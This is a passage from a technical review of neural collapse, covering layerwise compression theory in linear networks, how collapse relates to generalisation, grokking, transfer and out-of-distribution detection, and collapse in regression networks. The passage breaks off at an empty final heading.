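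To test this substitution, they trained a hybrid network with three nonlinear layers followed by five linear ones. On CIFAR-10, its rank and probe accuracy followed the same pattern as in the fully nonlinear network. In a separate experiment, adding linear layers to a two-layer nonlinear network improved test accuracy on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. A stack of linear layers computes a single linear map, so the benefit must come from the solution that training finds.

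They used two measures:

$$C_l=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W^l}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B^l},\qquad
D_l=1-\max_{c\neq c'}\frac{\langle\mu_c^l,\mu_{c'}^l\rangle}{\|\mu_c^l\|\,\|\mu_{c'}^l\|} .$$

$C_l$ measures compression, and lower values mean tighter classes. $C$ without a subscript is the number of classes. $D_l$ measures discrimination, and is 0 if two class means point in the same direction and 1 if the closest pair is at right angles. $D_l$ uses uncentred class means, and if these are equally long and at right angles to each other, they form a simplex once centred.

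$C_l$ can fall while the fuzziness stays the same. Suppose two classes have means at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and each has a variance of 0.01 horizontally and 1 vertically. A linear layer that halves the vertical coordinate lowers $C_l$ from 1.01 to 0.26. The fuzziness stays at 0.01 because the pseudoinverse is zero in the vertical direction. He and Su say that linear transformations leave fuzziness roughly unchanged, so they consider nonlinearity essential to their law. A theory of $C_l$ in linear networks therefore cannot by itself explain that law, even though both quantities fall geometrically.

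### The layerwise theorem

Wang and colleagues' theorem concerns a linear network with $L$ weight matrices, including the classifier, trained with squared error on equally large classes. It makes four assumptions:

- **Nearly orthonormal inputs.** The training inputs have length close to 1 and are almost at right angles to one another, with a deviation controlled by a number $\theta<\tfrac14$. This requires at least as many input dimensions as training examples.
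- **Minimum norm.** The product of all the weight matrices is the smallest matrix that maps every training input exactly to its label.
- **Balance.** Neighbouring weight matrices match in the sense that Jacot and colleagues require, exactly except at the last layer, where the match holds up to an error $\delta$.
- **Nearly low rank.** In each matrix before the classifier, all singular values except the $C$ largest and $C$ smallest are close to a number $\varepsilon$ below 1.

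If $\delta$, $\varepsilon$ and the variation among the middle singular values are small enough, each layer reduces $C_l$ by about the same factor. With $N$ examples per class,

$$\frac{C_{l+1}}{C_l}\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{N^{1/L}},\qquad
D_l\ \ge\ 1-32(\theta+4\delta)\Big(2-\frac{l+1}{L}\Big)-r_N ,$$

where the approximation holds up to constant factors, and $r_N$ vanishes as $N$ grows. Wang and colleagues summarise this as geometric compression and linear discrimination.

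For example, if $C_1=4$ and each layer halves it, then $C_8=4\cdot(\tfrac12)^7\approx0.03$. A typical feature vector starts out twice as far from its class mean as the class mean is from the global mean, and ends up only 18 percent as far. If $D_l$ begins at 0.2 and gains 0.1 per layer, the two measures change like this:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C_l$ | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
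| $D_l$ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The compression rate follows from how the network treats different directions:

1. The average of $N$ perpendicular unit vectors has length $1/\sqrt N$. The network must map this class mean to a label vector of length 1, so it stretches the class-mean directions by about $\sqrt N$ in total. Balance divides the stretching evenly, which gives $N^{1/(2L)}$ per layer.
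2. Differences between examples of the same class lie mostly in other directions, where each layer before the classifier multiplies lengths by about $\varepsilon$.
3. $C_l$ is a ratio of squared lengths, so each layer multiplies it by about $\varepsilon^2/N^{1/L}$.

With three classes of ten examples, six layers and $\varepsilon=0.3$, this factor is 0.061. Exactly orthonormal inputs have $C_0=13.5$, because two examples from the same class are as far apart as two examples from different classes. Five layers later, $C_5$ is about 0.00001.

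The value of $\varepsilon$ comes from the initial weights. Wang and colleagues analyse networks in which each weight matrix before the classifier starts by scaling every direction by the same number $\xi$. Before training, the network therefore shrinks all variation equally, and $C_l$ is the same at every layer. Training then changes only $2C$ directions in each matrix and leaves the rest at $\xi$, which makes $\varepsilon=\xi$. The relative compression therefore comes from amplifying the class means, while most within-class variation keeps shrinking at its initial rate. They proved this assuming that the inputs are exactly orthogonal, that there are as many dimensions as examples, and that training takes infinitely small steps and reaches an optimum.

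In experiments with six-layer linear networks and starting scales of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, $C_l$ fell geometrically and stayed between the theorem's upper and lower bounds.

### How far the theorem reaches

The result for discrimination is much weaker than the one for compression, because it only guarantees a lower bound on $D_l$ that rises linearly. The actual $D_l$ could follow any path above that bound. The assumption about the inputs also leaves $D_l$ little room to rise. With three classes, it already makes the class means of the raw inputs close enough to orthogonal that $D_0$ is above 0.9.

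The experiments also don't meet the theorem's conditions. Wang and colleagues give the imbalance at the last layer as $\delta=\xi^2\sqrt{d-C}$, where $d$ is the width. For their six-layer network with a width of 50 and $\xi=0.3$, this is about 0.62, whereas the theorem requires at most 0.0015. At 0.62, the lower bound on $D_l$ is far below zero, so it doesn't constrain $D_l$. The roughly linear rise they observed in $D_l$ is therefore an experimental finding that the theorem doesn't account for in that network.

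The theorem also leaves out the expansion stage, because it assumes linearly separable inputs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each, so its raw images can't satisfy this assumption. Expansion needs nonlinearity. For example, if a feature takes the values 1 and −1 in one class and 0.1 and −0.1 in another, both class means are zero, but after a ReLU they are 0.5 and 0.05.

Zarka, Guth and Mallat proved in *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) that ReLUs can separate class means in this way under suitable conditions. They explain compression by a different nonlinear operation, soft-thresholding, which moves every value towards zero by a fixed amount and sets small values to zero. This can reduce within-class variation while preserving the class means. A network they built from both operations matched ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with fewer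 layers. Nonlinear layers can therefore compress features in a way that the linear theory does not cover.

Still, Wang and colleagues found similar trends when their assumptions did not hold. $C_l$ fell approximately geometrically in nonlinear networks on synthetic data and in a VGG11 trained on ImageNet, and $D_l$ rose in both. On SST-5, a text dataset, features also became more compressed and better separated with depth. In linear networks with PyTorch's default initialisation, $C_l$ still fell geometrically, but the paper is inconsistent about $D_l$. The text describes an approximately linear rise, while a figure caption states that the pattern disappears.

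Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, derive geometric compression without assuming anything about the trained weights. They start from a probability distribution over the weights and calculate the most probable inner products between features, given the training labels. Each layer then multiplies $C_l$ by about $1-r/m$, where $m$ is the width and $r$ depends on the data and architecture. Over $L$ hidden layers, this gives

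$$\frac{C_L}{C_0}\approx e^{-rL/m}.$$

In wide networks, doubling both depth and width leaves the total compression almost unchanged. Gawade and colleagues assume nothing about the weights, but they make the strong assumption that the inputs are symmetric across all classes and across all examples within a class. Under this assumption, the class means form a simplex at every layer, so the theory can't explain how the simplex develops. In their trained networks, features compressed more slowly than predicted in the first layers and at about the predicted rate after that.

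### Why projection heads help

A projection head is a few layers that engineers add between the feature layer and the output during pretraining. They discard it afterwards and train a new classifier on the features beneath it. Wang and colleagues explain that this helps transfer because features become more compressed with each layer, so discarding the head removes the most compressed ones. Earlier studies had linked less compressed features to better transfer.

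Their formula also suggests why a longer head helps more. At a fixed feature layer $l$,

$$C_l\approx C_0\,\varepsilon^{2l}N^{-l/L}.$$

A head increases $L$ without changing $l$, so the same total stretching of the class means is spread over more layers, and less of it happens by layer $l$. For example, with 500 examples per class and features taken from layer 5, going from six layers to eleven makes $C_5$ about ten times larger if $\varepsilon$ stays the same.

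To test the idea, Wang and colleagues pretrained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-100 with heads of one to five layers. They then removed the heads and trained linear classifiers on CIFAR-10. Networks with longer heads had less compressed features and higher accuracy on the new task. The results fit the explanation, but they don't prove that lower compression caused the improvement, because the head may change the features in other ways too.

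### Collapse in intermediate layers

*Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) measured the properties of neural collapse throughout ordinary nonlinear classifiers. It used a six-layer fully connected network, VGG11 and ResNet18, trained on five image datasets. In most cases, NC1 fell steadily through the shallower layers and then levelled off, so most of the grouping by class happened early. The angles between class means continued to approach those of a simplex in the later layers, which mainly improved the separation between classes.

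This appears to conflict with the tunnel effect, in which the later layers compress the features. The conflict may be partly due to Parker and colleagues' use of the pseudoinverse version of NC1. A later layer can lower the rank and $C_l$ without changing this measure, by discarding directions in which the class means do not differ. But the measure can't explain why He and Su found no plateau, since they used the same one. Their networks were smaller, had batch normalisation and were selected for a good fit.

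Networks use more of their depth on harder tasks. On MNIST and SVHN, the nearest-mean rule agreed with the network's final answers on the training images well before the last layer. On CIFAR-100, the two agreed fully only in the final layers, and within-class variability did not decrease significantly during training. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) similarly found that the more labels were corrupted, the deeper the layer at which the nearest-mean rule could separate the classes.

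Hui and colleagues tracked collapse during training in a network with three hidden layers, using 1,000 MNIST images. The last hidden layer collapsed first and furthest, and the layer before it collapsed later and less. They called this cascading collapse. Their result is compatible with He and Su's finding that lower layers learn first, because the two studies measured different things. He and Su compared each layer with the one before it, whereas Hui and colleagues measured the total spread remaining at each layer, which at the last layer reflects the compression in all the earlier layers too.

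### Changing links between units

All these measures concern distances and angles. When Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto compared halves of a class, they instead used correlations, which reflect how the units in a layer vary together. They treated each correlation as a link between two units, ignoring its sign. They kept the strongest set of links that connects all the units without forming a loop, and sorted those links by strength. They measured the difference between two classes, or two halves of one class, as the average squared difference between the sorted lists.

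By the terminal phase, the difference between halves in the last hidden layer had grown to 81 times its initial value on MNIST, 242 times on FashionMNIST, 61 times on CIFAR-10 and 14 times on CIFAR-100. From the third hidden layer onwards (the fourth on CIFAR-100), the increase was larger in deeper layers. The differences between classes also grew but were very uneven, unlike the equal distances in a simplex.

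This doesn't contradict variability collapse, since correlations don't depend on the size of the scatter. Units that stop responding to a class explain only part of the change. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto gave such units a correlation of zero, which distorts the comparison. When they kept only the units that were silent for fewer than 20 percent of classes, the differences within a class still rose 63-fold on MNIST, 217-fold on FashionMNIST and 47-fold on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 only 161 of 4,096 units remained, too few for a reliable result. All the networks used ReLU and squared error. Activation functions that never output exact zeros, such as GELU, would avoid silent units. The study didn't test whether collapse causes the correlations to vary.

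## Does more collapse mean better predictions or more reusable features?

Neural collapse describes training examples, but a network's value depends on how it handles new inputs. Networks often become slightly more accurate on new examples of their training classes as they collapse, but they can be just as accurate without collapsing. Collapse can erase distinctions that are needed when the features are reused for a new task. It is more useful for recognising inputs that belong to none of the training classes.

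### Accuracy after zero error

Papyan and colleagues argued that collapse improves both accuracy on new data and robustness. For each of their 21 pairings of dataset and network, they compared test accuracy at the epoch when training error first reached zero with test accuracy at the end of training. It rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points and a mean of 0.50. The largest gains and all the losses were:

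| Dataset and network | At zero error (%) | At the last epoch (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, DenseNet | 67.79 | 70.81 | +3.02 |
| ImageNet, VGG | 47.26 | 50.12 | +2.86 |
| STL-10, VGG | 65.15 | 68.00 | +2.85 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 77.19 | 76.56 | −0.63 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 65.41 | 64.45 | −0.96 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 65.04 | 62.38 | −2.66 |

Without the three largest gains, the mean improvement is only about 0.1 points. The comparison also favours the last epoch, because the team chose the learning rate that gave each network the lowest test error at that epoch.

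To measure robustness, they used DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's answer. They ran it on 100 test images per pairing and divided the size of each change by the size of the image. During the terminal phase this ratio rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245, so a few networks must have gained far more than the rest. Most of the improvement in robustness came in this phase. But the loss was still falling and the weights were still changing then, so the timing alone doesn't establish that collapse caused either benefit.

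### Collapse on new images

Hui and colleagues argued that much of the confusion about generalisation comes from not specifying which data collapse. They defined two kinds of test collapse, both of which assume unlimited training time on a fixed training set. In weak test collapse, the features of every new input converge to one of $C$ points, possibly the wrong one. In strong test collapse, they converge to the point for the input's most probable class. Each definition must hold for training sets of every size.

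Strong test collapse is not feasible. It would mean that a network trained on ten images sends practically every new image to the correct point, so its features would give the best possible classification. Weak test collapse is possible in principle. An engineer can take any trained network and add layers that replace its features with a code for the predicted class. The new network's features occupy only $C$ points, but it makes the same predictions as before, including the same errors.

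In experiments with ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets, neither kind occurred. The spread of the test features levelled off well above that of the training features. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* reports a smaller gap in networks that had not collapsed after a standard amount of training, with held-out NC1 within a factor of ten of training NC1.

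Hui and colleagues then varied the size of the training set, training a ResNet18 on 12,500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and a VGG11 on subsets of FashionMNIST. With fewer training images, the features collapsed more on the training data but less on the test data, and the networks were less accurate.

The experiment rules out using training collapse to rank networks trained on different amounts of data, but it doesn't show that training collapse lowers accuracy. Hui and colleagues stopped training once the loss reached one millionth, and they expect the training spread to reach zero for every dataset size if training never stops. They also warn against crediting the better accuracy to the tighter test features, since widely scattered features would produce errors anyway.

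### Sudden late generalisation

In grokking, a network fits its training set early, performs poorly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, attribute it to a late fall in within-class variance.

Their argument starts from a bound on the error rate. Rescale the features so that none is longer than 1. Let $v_c$ be the variance of the features of class $c$ over all possible inputs, including those outside the training set. Let $m_{ck}$ be the distance from the mean of class $c$ to its boundary with class $k$, or zero if the mean is on the wrong side. If $\pi_c$ is the share of inputs in class $c$ and the last layer has no biases, then

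$$\Pr(\text{error})\ \le\ \sum_c \pi_c\sum_{k\ne c}\frac{v_c}{v_c+m_{ck}^2}.$$

When two class means each lie 0.5 from the boundary, the bound falls from 50 percent to 3.8 percent as the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.01. Test accuracy can therefore improve long after training accuracy has reached 100 percent, as long as the class means stay apart.

Two further results connect this to training collapse. The first is that the difference between the variance over all inputs and over $n_c$ training examples shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n_c}$, multiplied by a constant that depends on the sizes of the weight matrices and can be large. The constant must be large for a network that memorises random labels, because its training features collapse but the features of new images cannot cluster by label.

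The second result concerns time. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the numbers of training steps that suffice for a low loss and for a low within-class variance are, up to constants,

$$\tau_1\sim\frac1\eta\log\frac1{\epsilon_1},\qquad \tau_2\sim\frac1{\lambda\eta}\log\frac1{\epsilon_2},$$

where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set how low each must get. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the second formula has an extra factor of 100. Weak weight decay can therefore leave a long delay between fitting the data and collapsing. The proof builds on the theorem of Jacot and colleagues for networks that end in linear layers, and it requires squared error and special starting weights. It gives a time by which collapse has happened, so it allows a delay without proving that one must occur.

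Sakamoto and Sato tested their explanation on a four-layer network that learned MNIST from starting weights eight times larger than usual, a setting known to produce grokking. The within-class spread of the training features fell when test accuracy rose, long after the network had fitted the training set. In the run they examined most closely, test accuracy was 88 percent by step 100,000. Stronger weight decay made the spread fall and test accuracy rise earlier. These results fit their explanation well, but weight decay affects more than the spread of the features and could have caused the two changes separately.

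### Preventing collapse

In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, and observed a different order of events. The features began to cluster while the network was still memorising its examples, well before it generalised.

They also tested directly whether a network needs to collapse, by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a loss that favoured spread-out classes and closer class means. After a brief drop, the ratio of within-class spread to the distance between means rose for the rest of training, and the angles between the means moved away from those of a simplex. Training and validation accuracy stayed the same as in an ordinary network. This is better evidence than a correlation, and it shows that the network could generalise without collapsing.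 The result is compatible with Sakamoto and Sato's bound, which implies that low variance is sufficient for a low error rate when the means are well placed, but not that it is necessary.

Han and colleagues propose that flatness matters more than collapse. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. They proved that full collapse leads to flatness as the classifier's weights grow, which could explain why flatness and collapse often appear together. When they penalised flat solutions throughout training, validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed around 60 percent, compared with about 78 percent at best. When they removed the penalty partway through, accuracy recovered.

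The case that flatness matters is weaker than the case that collapse is unnecessary. The penalty works only while the network's predictions are uncertain, but cross-entropy pushes the network towards certainty, and this conflict could itself lower accuracy. Han and colleagues also note that encouraging flatter solutions than usual brings little improvement.

### Information that the label doesn't need

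The information bottleneck is a theory of what good features should keep. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For an input $X$, its label $Y$ and its features $Z$, the aim is to minimise

$$I(Z;X)-\beta\,I(Z;Y).$$

The first term measures how much information the features contain about the input, the second measures how much they contain about the label, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. Earlier experiments had suggested that networks first fit their data and later discard information about the input that doesn't help predict the label.

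Sakamoto and Sato link the second stage to collapse. In an ordinary network, the information in the features can be infinite, so they add a small amount of random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The excess information then satisfies

$$I(Z;X)-I(Z;Y)\ \le\ \frac{v}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $v$ is the average within-class variance of the rescaled features. With $\sigma=0.1$, lowering $v$ from 0.25 to 0.01 reduces the limit from 12.5 to 0.5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With $\sigma=0.01$, both limits are a hundred times higher. The trend is therefore more meaningful than the values, which depend on how much noise one adds.

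In the MNIST experiments, estimates of the excess information fell as the features within each class clustered more tightly, and they fell earlier with stronger weight decay. Mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors, and some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true value. A second measure of statistical dependence showed the same pattern.

If features collapse completely, they carry no information beyond the class label. That is ideal for one task, but which information is excess depends on the labels. A network trained to tell animals from objects doesn't need to distinguish a cat from a horse, but a later task might require it.

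### Coarse labels, fine distinctions

Hui and colleagues gave a simple example of how collapse can make features less reusable. Suppose a dataset contains ten equally common kinds of image, as CIFAR-10 does, and a network learns to sort them into two groups of five. If the network undergoes even weak test collapse, the features of every image land on one of two points. A new classifier trained on those features to tell all ten kinds apart receives only two different inputs. It can therefore give at most two different answers, which limits its accuracy to 20 percent.

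Complete test collapse did not occur in their experiments, so they also examined the effect of partial collapse on training data. They trained networks on coarse labels and saved them at several points. They then replaced the last layer and trained each whole network further on finer labels, a procedure called fine-tuning:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | three hidden layers | ResNet18 |
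| First task | odd or even digit, 1,000 images | vehicle or animal, 20,000 images |
| Second task | ten digits, 500 new images | eight of the ten classes, 10,000 new images |

On both datasets, the saved networks with more collapse reached lower accuracy on the second task. Collapse may not be the cause, because the more collapsed networks had generally trained for longer, and other changes in their weights may have made them harder to adapt. The MNIST result is also imprecise because the second test set had only 100 images.

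### When collapse extends to new classes

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, had reached a more favourable conclusion. They were trying to explain why a network trained on many classes can learn new ones from only a few examples. For each pair of classes, they measured

$$V_{ij}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_i+\operatorname{Var}_j}{2\,\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2},$$

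where $\operatorname{Var}_i$ is the average squared distance of features from the mean of class $i$. The argument has three steps:

1. If $V$ is small on the training examples, it is also small on new examples of the same classes, with a gap that typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples per class.
2. If $V$ is small on average across $l$ training classes, it is expected to be small for new classes too, with a gap that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt l$. This assumes that new and old classes come from the same distribution of classes, and that the features keep every pair of class means some minimum distance apart.
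3. If $V$ is small for $k$ new classes, a nearest-mean classifier with $n$ labelled examples of each has an expected error of at most $16(k-1)V(1+1/n)$.

For five classes with five examples each, the bound in step 3 is $76.8\,V$, so it guarantees better accuracy than guessing only when $V$ is below about 0.01. Galanti and colleagues also derive much tighter bounds for features that follow a Gaussian distribution.

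In one study, researchers trained wide ResNets and plain convolutional networks on 5 to 60 classes from four image datasets. They then froze the features and trained a new linear classifier on a few examples of classes the network had never seen. With more training classes, the features of new classes became more tightly clustered and accuracy on them rose. But the training classes were less collapsed, because telling more classes apart is harder. Strong collapse on the original task is therefore a poor predictor of transfer when the number of training classes varies. Transfer was better when the new classes had low spread, though on every dataset except EMNIST, which contains handwritten characters, that spread was still fairly large compared with the spread of the training classes.

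Stopping training earlier also improved accuracy on new classes. On Mini-ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, Galanti and colleagues measured accuracy with five examples per new class. It averaged 72.4 percent over epochs 90 to 100, but was 74.7 percent when they chose the network from the first 60 epochs with the highest test accuracy on the original classes. Accuracy also improved on the two other datasets they compared. This agrees with Hui and colleagues' finding that later, more collapsed networks transfer worse.

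The two teams disagree mostly about what counts as collapse, because they use different limits. Galanti and colleagues show that the spread on new data approaches the spread on training data as the numbers of examples and classes grow. Hui and colleagues keep the dataset fixed and ask whether the spread on new data reaches zero as training continues indefinitely. More data can reduce that spread even if it never reaches zero for a dataset of fixed size.

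The example with two groups of five doesn't contradict the theory of Galanti and colleagues either, because it breaks the theory's assumptions. It has only two training classes, and the new classes are subdivisions of them. If cats and horses are mapped to the same point, the distance between their means is zero, so there is no positive minimum distance between class means.

### Which new classes benefit

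Similarity between old and new classes matters as well as their number. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, studied two-layer networks after a single training step. With two equally large training classes, the learned part of the features depends on a new input $x$ only through its inner product with

$$\beta=\tfrac12\,(\bar x_1-\bar x_2),$$

where $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ are the average inputs of the two classes. If two new classes fall on opposite sides of the old boundary, training moves their features apart. If they fall on the same side, as cats and horses do when the network has learned to separate animals from vehicles, training makes their features more alike. Inputs at right angles to $\beta$ differ only through the network's random starting weights.

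One training step is far from the terminal phase, but Yoo and colleagues found similar results in experiments on ordinary networks. They used photographs of cars, birds, products and clothing, along with ImageNet. Unseen classes usually formed better clusters when they came from the same domain as the training classes, and adding training classes helped only when they were related. The assumption that old and new classes come from the same distribution therefore matters in practice.

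New classes also don't need to collapse in every direction. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning (2026)* argues that, for networks trained without labels, only the spread along the directions that affect the decision has to be small. In the earlier example, the two classes have means at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ and variances of 0.01 horizontally and 1 vertically. $V$ is 0.25 over both directions but only 0.0025 along the line between the means, and a boundary halfway between them separates the classes almost perfectly. The vertical variation doesn't hurt this classification and might help with a different task.

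Some methods therefore deliberately stop short of full collapse. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities (2026)* processes frozen features by training towards a simplex and uses the ratio of within-class to between-class scatter to decide when to stop. Stopping this way raised average accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points over training for the maximum length.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

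A classifier for a hundred kinds of object will assign one of its hundred labels to any image, even a picture of something else. Out-of-distribution detection aims to flag inputs that belong to none of the known classes. This should be easier when the features within each class are tightly clustered, because that leaves more empty space for unfamiliar inputs.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compared the layers of a VGG17 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger collapse were better at detecting unfamiliar images (a correlation of 0.77), but their features were less useful for classifying new classes (−0.60).

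They then designed a network to do both jobs in different places. Its main part, the encoder, has an extra loss that pushes each feature vector away from its nearest neighbour, which works against collapse. Two further layers, the projector, have fixed simplex weights that encourage it. (Unlike the projection heads that engineers discard to improve transfer, this projector stays in use for detection.) The results, averaged over eight unfamiliar datasets, were:

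| Network and part | NC1 | Error on new classes (%) | Unfamiliar images accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, encoder | 2.18 | 41.9 | 87.6 |
| VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 66.4 | 65.1 |
| ResNet18, encoder | 1.76 | 47.7 | 86.2 |
| ResNet18, projector | 0.34 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| ViT-Tiny, encoder | 5.77 | 52.6 | 90.9 |
| ViT-Tiny, projector | 2.75 | 63.5 | 83.2 |

The last column uses a threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar images. In all three networks, the more collapsed part is better at detecting unfamiliar images but transfers worse. The two parts also differ in depth and in whether their weights can change, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of collapse.

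Comparisons with ordinary networks also make the cause less certain. For VGG17, error on new classes fell from 49.5 to 41.9 percent, but most or all of this gain may come from replacing batch normalisation with a method that doesn't depend on the other images in a batch. The design that reached 41.9 percent had an error of 52.0 percent when it used batch normalisation. Harun and colleagues attribute this difference to weaker collapse, though the new normalisation method could help in other ways. For ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, detection improved even though the projector was slightly less collapsed than the ordinary network's features (an NC1 of 2.75 compared with 2.47).

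Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, use the geometry of collapse without retraining the network. Their method computes the Mahalanobis distance from an input's features to every class mean, which counts a difference for less in directions where classes naturally vary more. Earlier detectors used only the distance to the nearest class. MahaVar also considers how much the distances vary:

$$S=-\min_c d_c+\alpha\,\operatorname{Var}_c(d_c),$$

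where $d_c$ is the squared distance to class $c$ and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. A higher score means that the input is more likely to be familiar.

The triangle of three classes shows why, using ordinary distances. A point at one corner has squared distances of 0, 3 and 3 from the class means, and their variance is 2. A point at the centre has squared distances of 1, 1 and 1, so the variance is zero. Familiar inputs should therefore have one small distance and many large ones, while unfamiliar inputs should be more evenly distant from all classes. Kim and Yoon prove this under certain conditions, including that the means form a simplex and that every familiar input lies closer to its own class mean than to any other. The last condition allows some spread, but it fails whenever the nearest-mean rule would misclassify a familiar input.

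On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, adding the variance term lowered the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 47.4 to 44.7 percent. It also raised the share of cases in which the score ranked a familiar image above an unfamiliar one from 87.8 to 88.6 percent. The variance term alone ranked them correctly only 59.9 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. This second gain, in ranking, was about 1.2 points for ResNet-50 and Swin-B, which have more features than ImageNet has classes, but only 0.3 points for ViT-B, whose 768 features are too few for a simplex of a thousand classes.

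## What collapses when the target is a number or an action?

When a network predicts numbers, such as a person's age or the torque on a robot's joint, its features lose most of their variation and shrink onto a flat subspace with one dimension for each number predicted. They don't gather around class means, as a classifier's features do, because there are no classes. In networks that learn to control a robot from camera images, the features do form clusters, but researchers have to work out which classes the clusters correspond to.

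### Neural regression collapse

In regression, each training input has a target $y_i$, a vector of $t$ numbers. The network predicts $Wh_i+b$, and training minimises the squared error plus weight decay. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, define neural regression collapse by three properties. Let $\hat h_i$ be the feature vector of example $i$ scaled to length one, and let $N$ be the number of examples. $P_H$ projects onto the $t$ directions in which the features vary most (their first $t$ principal components), $P_W$ projects onto the span of the rows of $W$, and $\Sigma_Y$ is the covariance matrix of the targets. Then

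$$\text{NRC1}=\frac1N\sum_i\|\hat h_i-P_H\hat h_i\|^2\to0,\qquad \text{NRC2}=\frac1N\sum_i\|\hat h_i-P_W\hat h_i\|^2\to0,$$

$$\text{NRC3}=\left\|\frac{WW^\top}{\|WW^\top\|_F}-\frac{\Sigma_Y^{1/2}-\sqrt\gamma\,I}{\|\Sigma_Y^{1/2}-\sqrt\gamma\,I\|_F}\right\|_F^2\to0$$

for some $\gamma$ between zero and the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_Y$.

An NRC1 of 0.01 means that, on average, 1 percent of a feature vector's squared length lies outside the $t$-dimensional subspace. In NRC2, the counterpart of self-duality, the features and the output weights come to occupy the same subspace. NRC3 describes the lengths and angles of the weight vectors, which depend on how the targets vary together. If the targets are uncorrelated, the weight vectors are at right angles.

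Andriopoulos and colleagues tested these properties on six datasets. Three come from the simulated robots Swimmer, Reacher and Hopper, where the inputs describe the robot's joints and the targets are the torques that an expert controller applied. Two come from the CARLA driving simulator and pair camera images with speed, or with speed and steering angle. UTKFace pairs photographs of faces with ages. The features had 256 or 512 dimensions and the targets had one to three. On every dataset, NRC1 and NRC2 fell towards zero during training, and practically all the variance was eventually in the first $t$ principal components.

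The evidence for NRC3 is weaker because the team chose the $\gamma$ that best fitted each trained network. With two targets, $WW^\top$ has only two free numbers once its scale is removed, and $\gamma$ can be adjusted to fit one of them. With a single target, NRC3 is always zero.

### A plane instead of points

The unconstrained features model explains all three properties. With squared error, it minimises

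$$\frac1{2N}\sum_i\|Wh_i+b-y_i\|^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2N}\sum_i\|h_i\|^2+\frac{\lambda_W}2\|W\|_F^2 .$$

As in classification, the features and weights use the same directions of feature space at the optimum. $W$ has only $t$ rows, so there are at most $t$ such directions, which gives NRC1 and NRC2. Andriopoulos and colleagues also prove that if $c=\lambda_W\lambda_H$ is smaller than every eigenvalue of $\Sigma_Y$, then

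$$WW^\top=\sqrt{\lambda_H/\lambda_W}\,\big(\Sigma_Y^{1/2}-\sqrt c\,I\big),$$

which is NRC3 with $\gamma=c$.

Take four training examples with targets $(2,2)$, $(-2,-2)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Each of the two numbers has a variance of 2.5, and their correlation is 0.6:

$$\Sigma_Y=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&1.5\\1.5&2.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_Y^{1/2}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\lambda_W=\lambda_H=0.1$, the diagonal entries of $WW^\top$ are 1.4 and the others are 0.5, so the two weight vectors are equally long and 69 degrees apart. However many dimensions the feature space has, the features lie in one plane:

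| Target | Features, as coordinates in the plane | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| $(2,\,2)$ | $(1.38,\,1.38)$ | $(1.9,\,1.9)$ |
| $(-2,\,-2)$ | $(-1.38,\,-1.38)$ | $(-1.9,\,-1.9)$ |
| $(1,\,-1)$ | $(0.95,\,-0.95)$ | $(0.9,\,-0.9)$ |
| $(-1,\,1)$ | $(-0.95,\,0.95)$ | $(-0.9,\,0.9)$ |

The four feature vectors stay apart because a network that merged two of them would have to make the same prediction for both. In this model, the features are a linear function of the target, so differences between inputs disappear when they don't affect the target. If the target is age, photographs of two different 40-year-olds would have the same features, and a photograph of a 41-year-old would have similar ones. Classification is the special case in which thousands of inputs share exactly the same target.

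The model again guarantees collapse only with a penalty. In the experiments, networks trained without weight decay did not collapse, while a little weight decay was enough to produce all three properties. *Neural Multivariate Regression* (2025) uses the same model to compare the training error of one network that predicts several targets with that of separate networks that predict one target each.

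### When too much disappears

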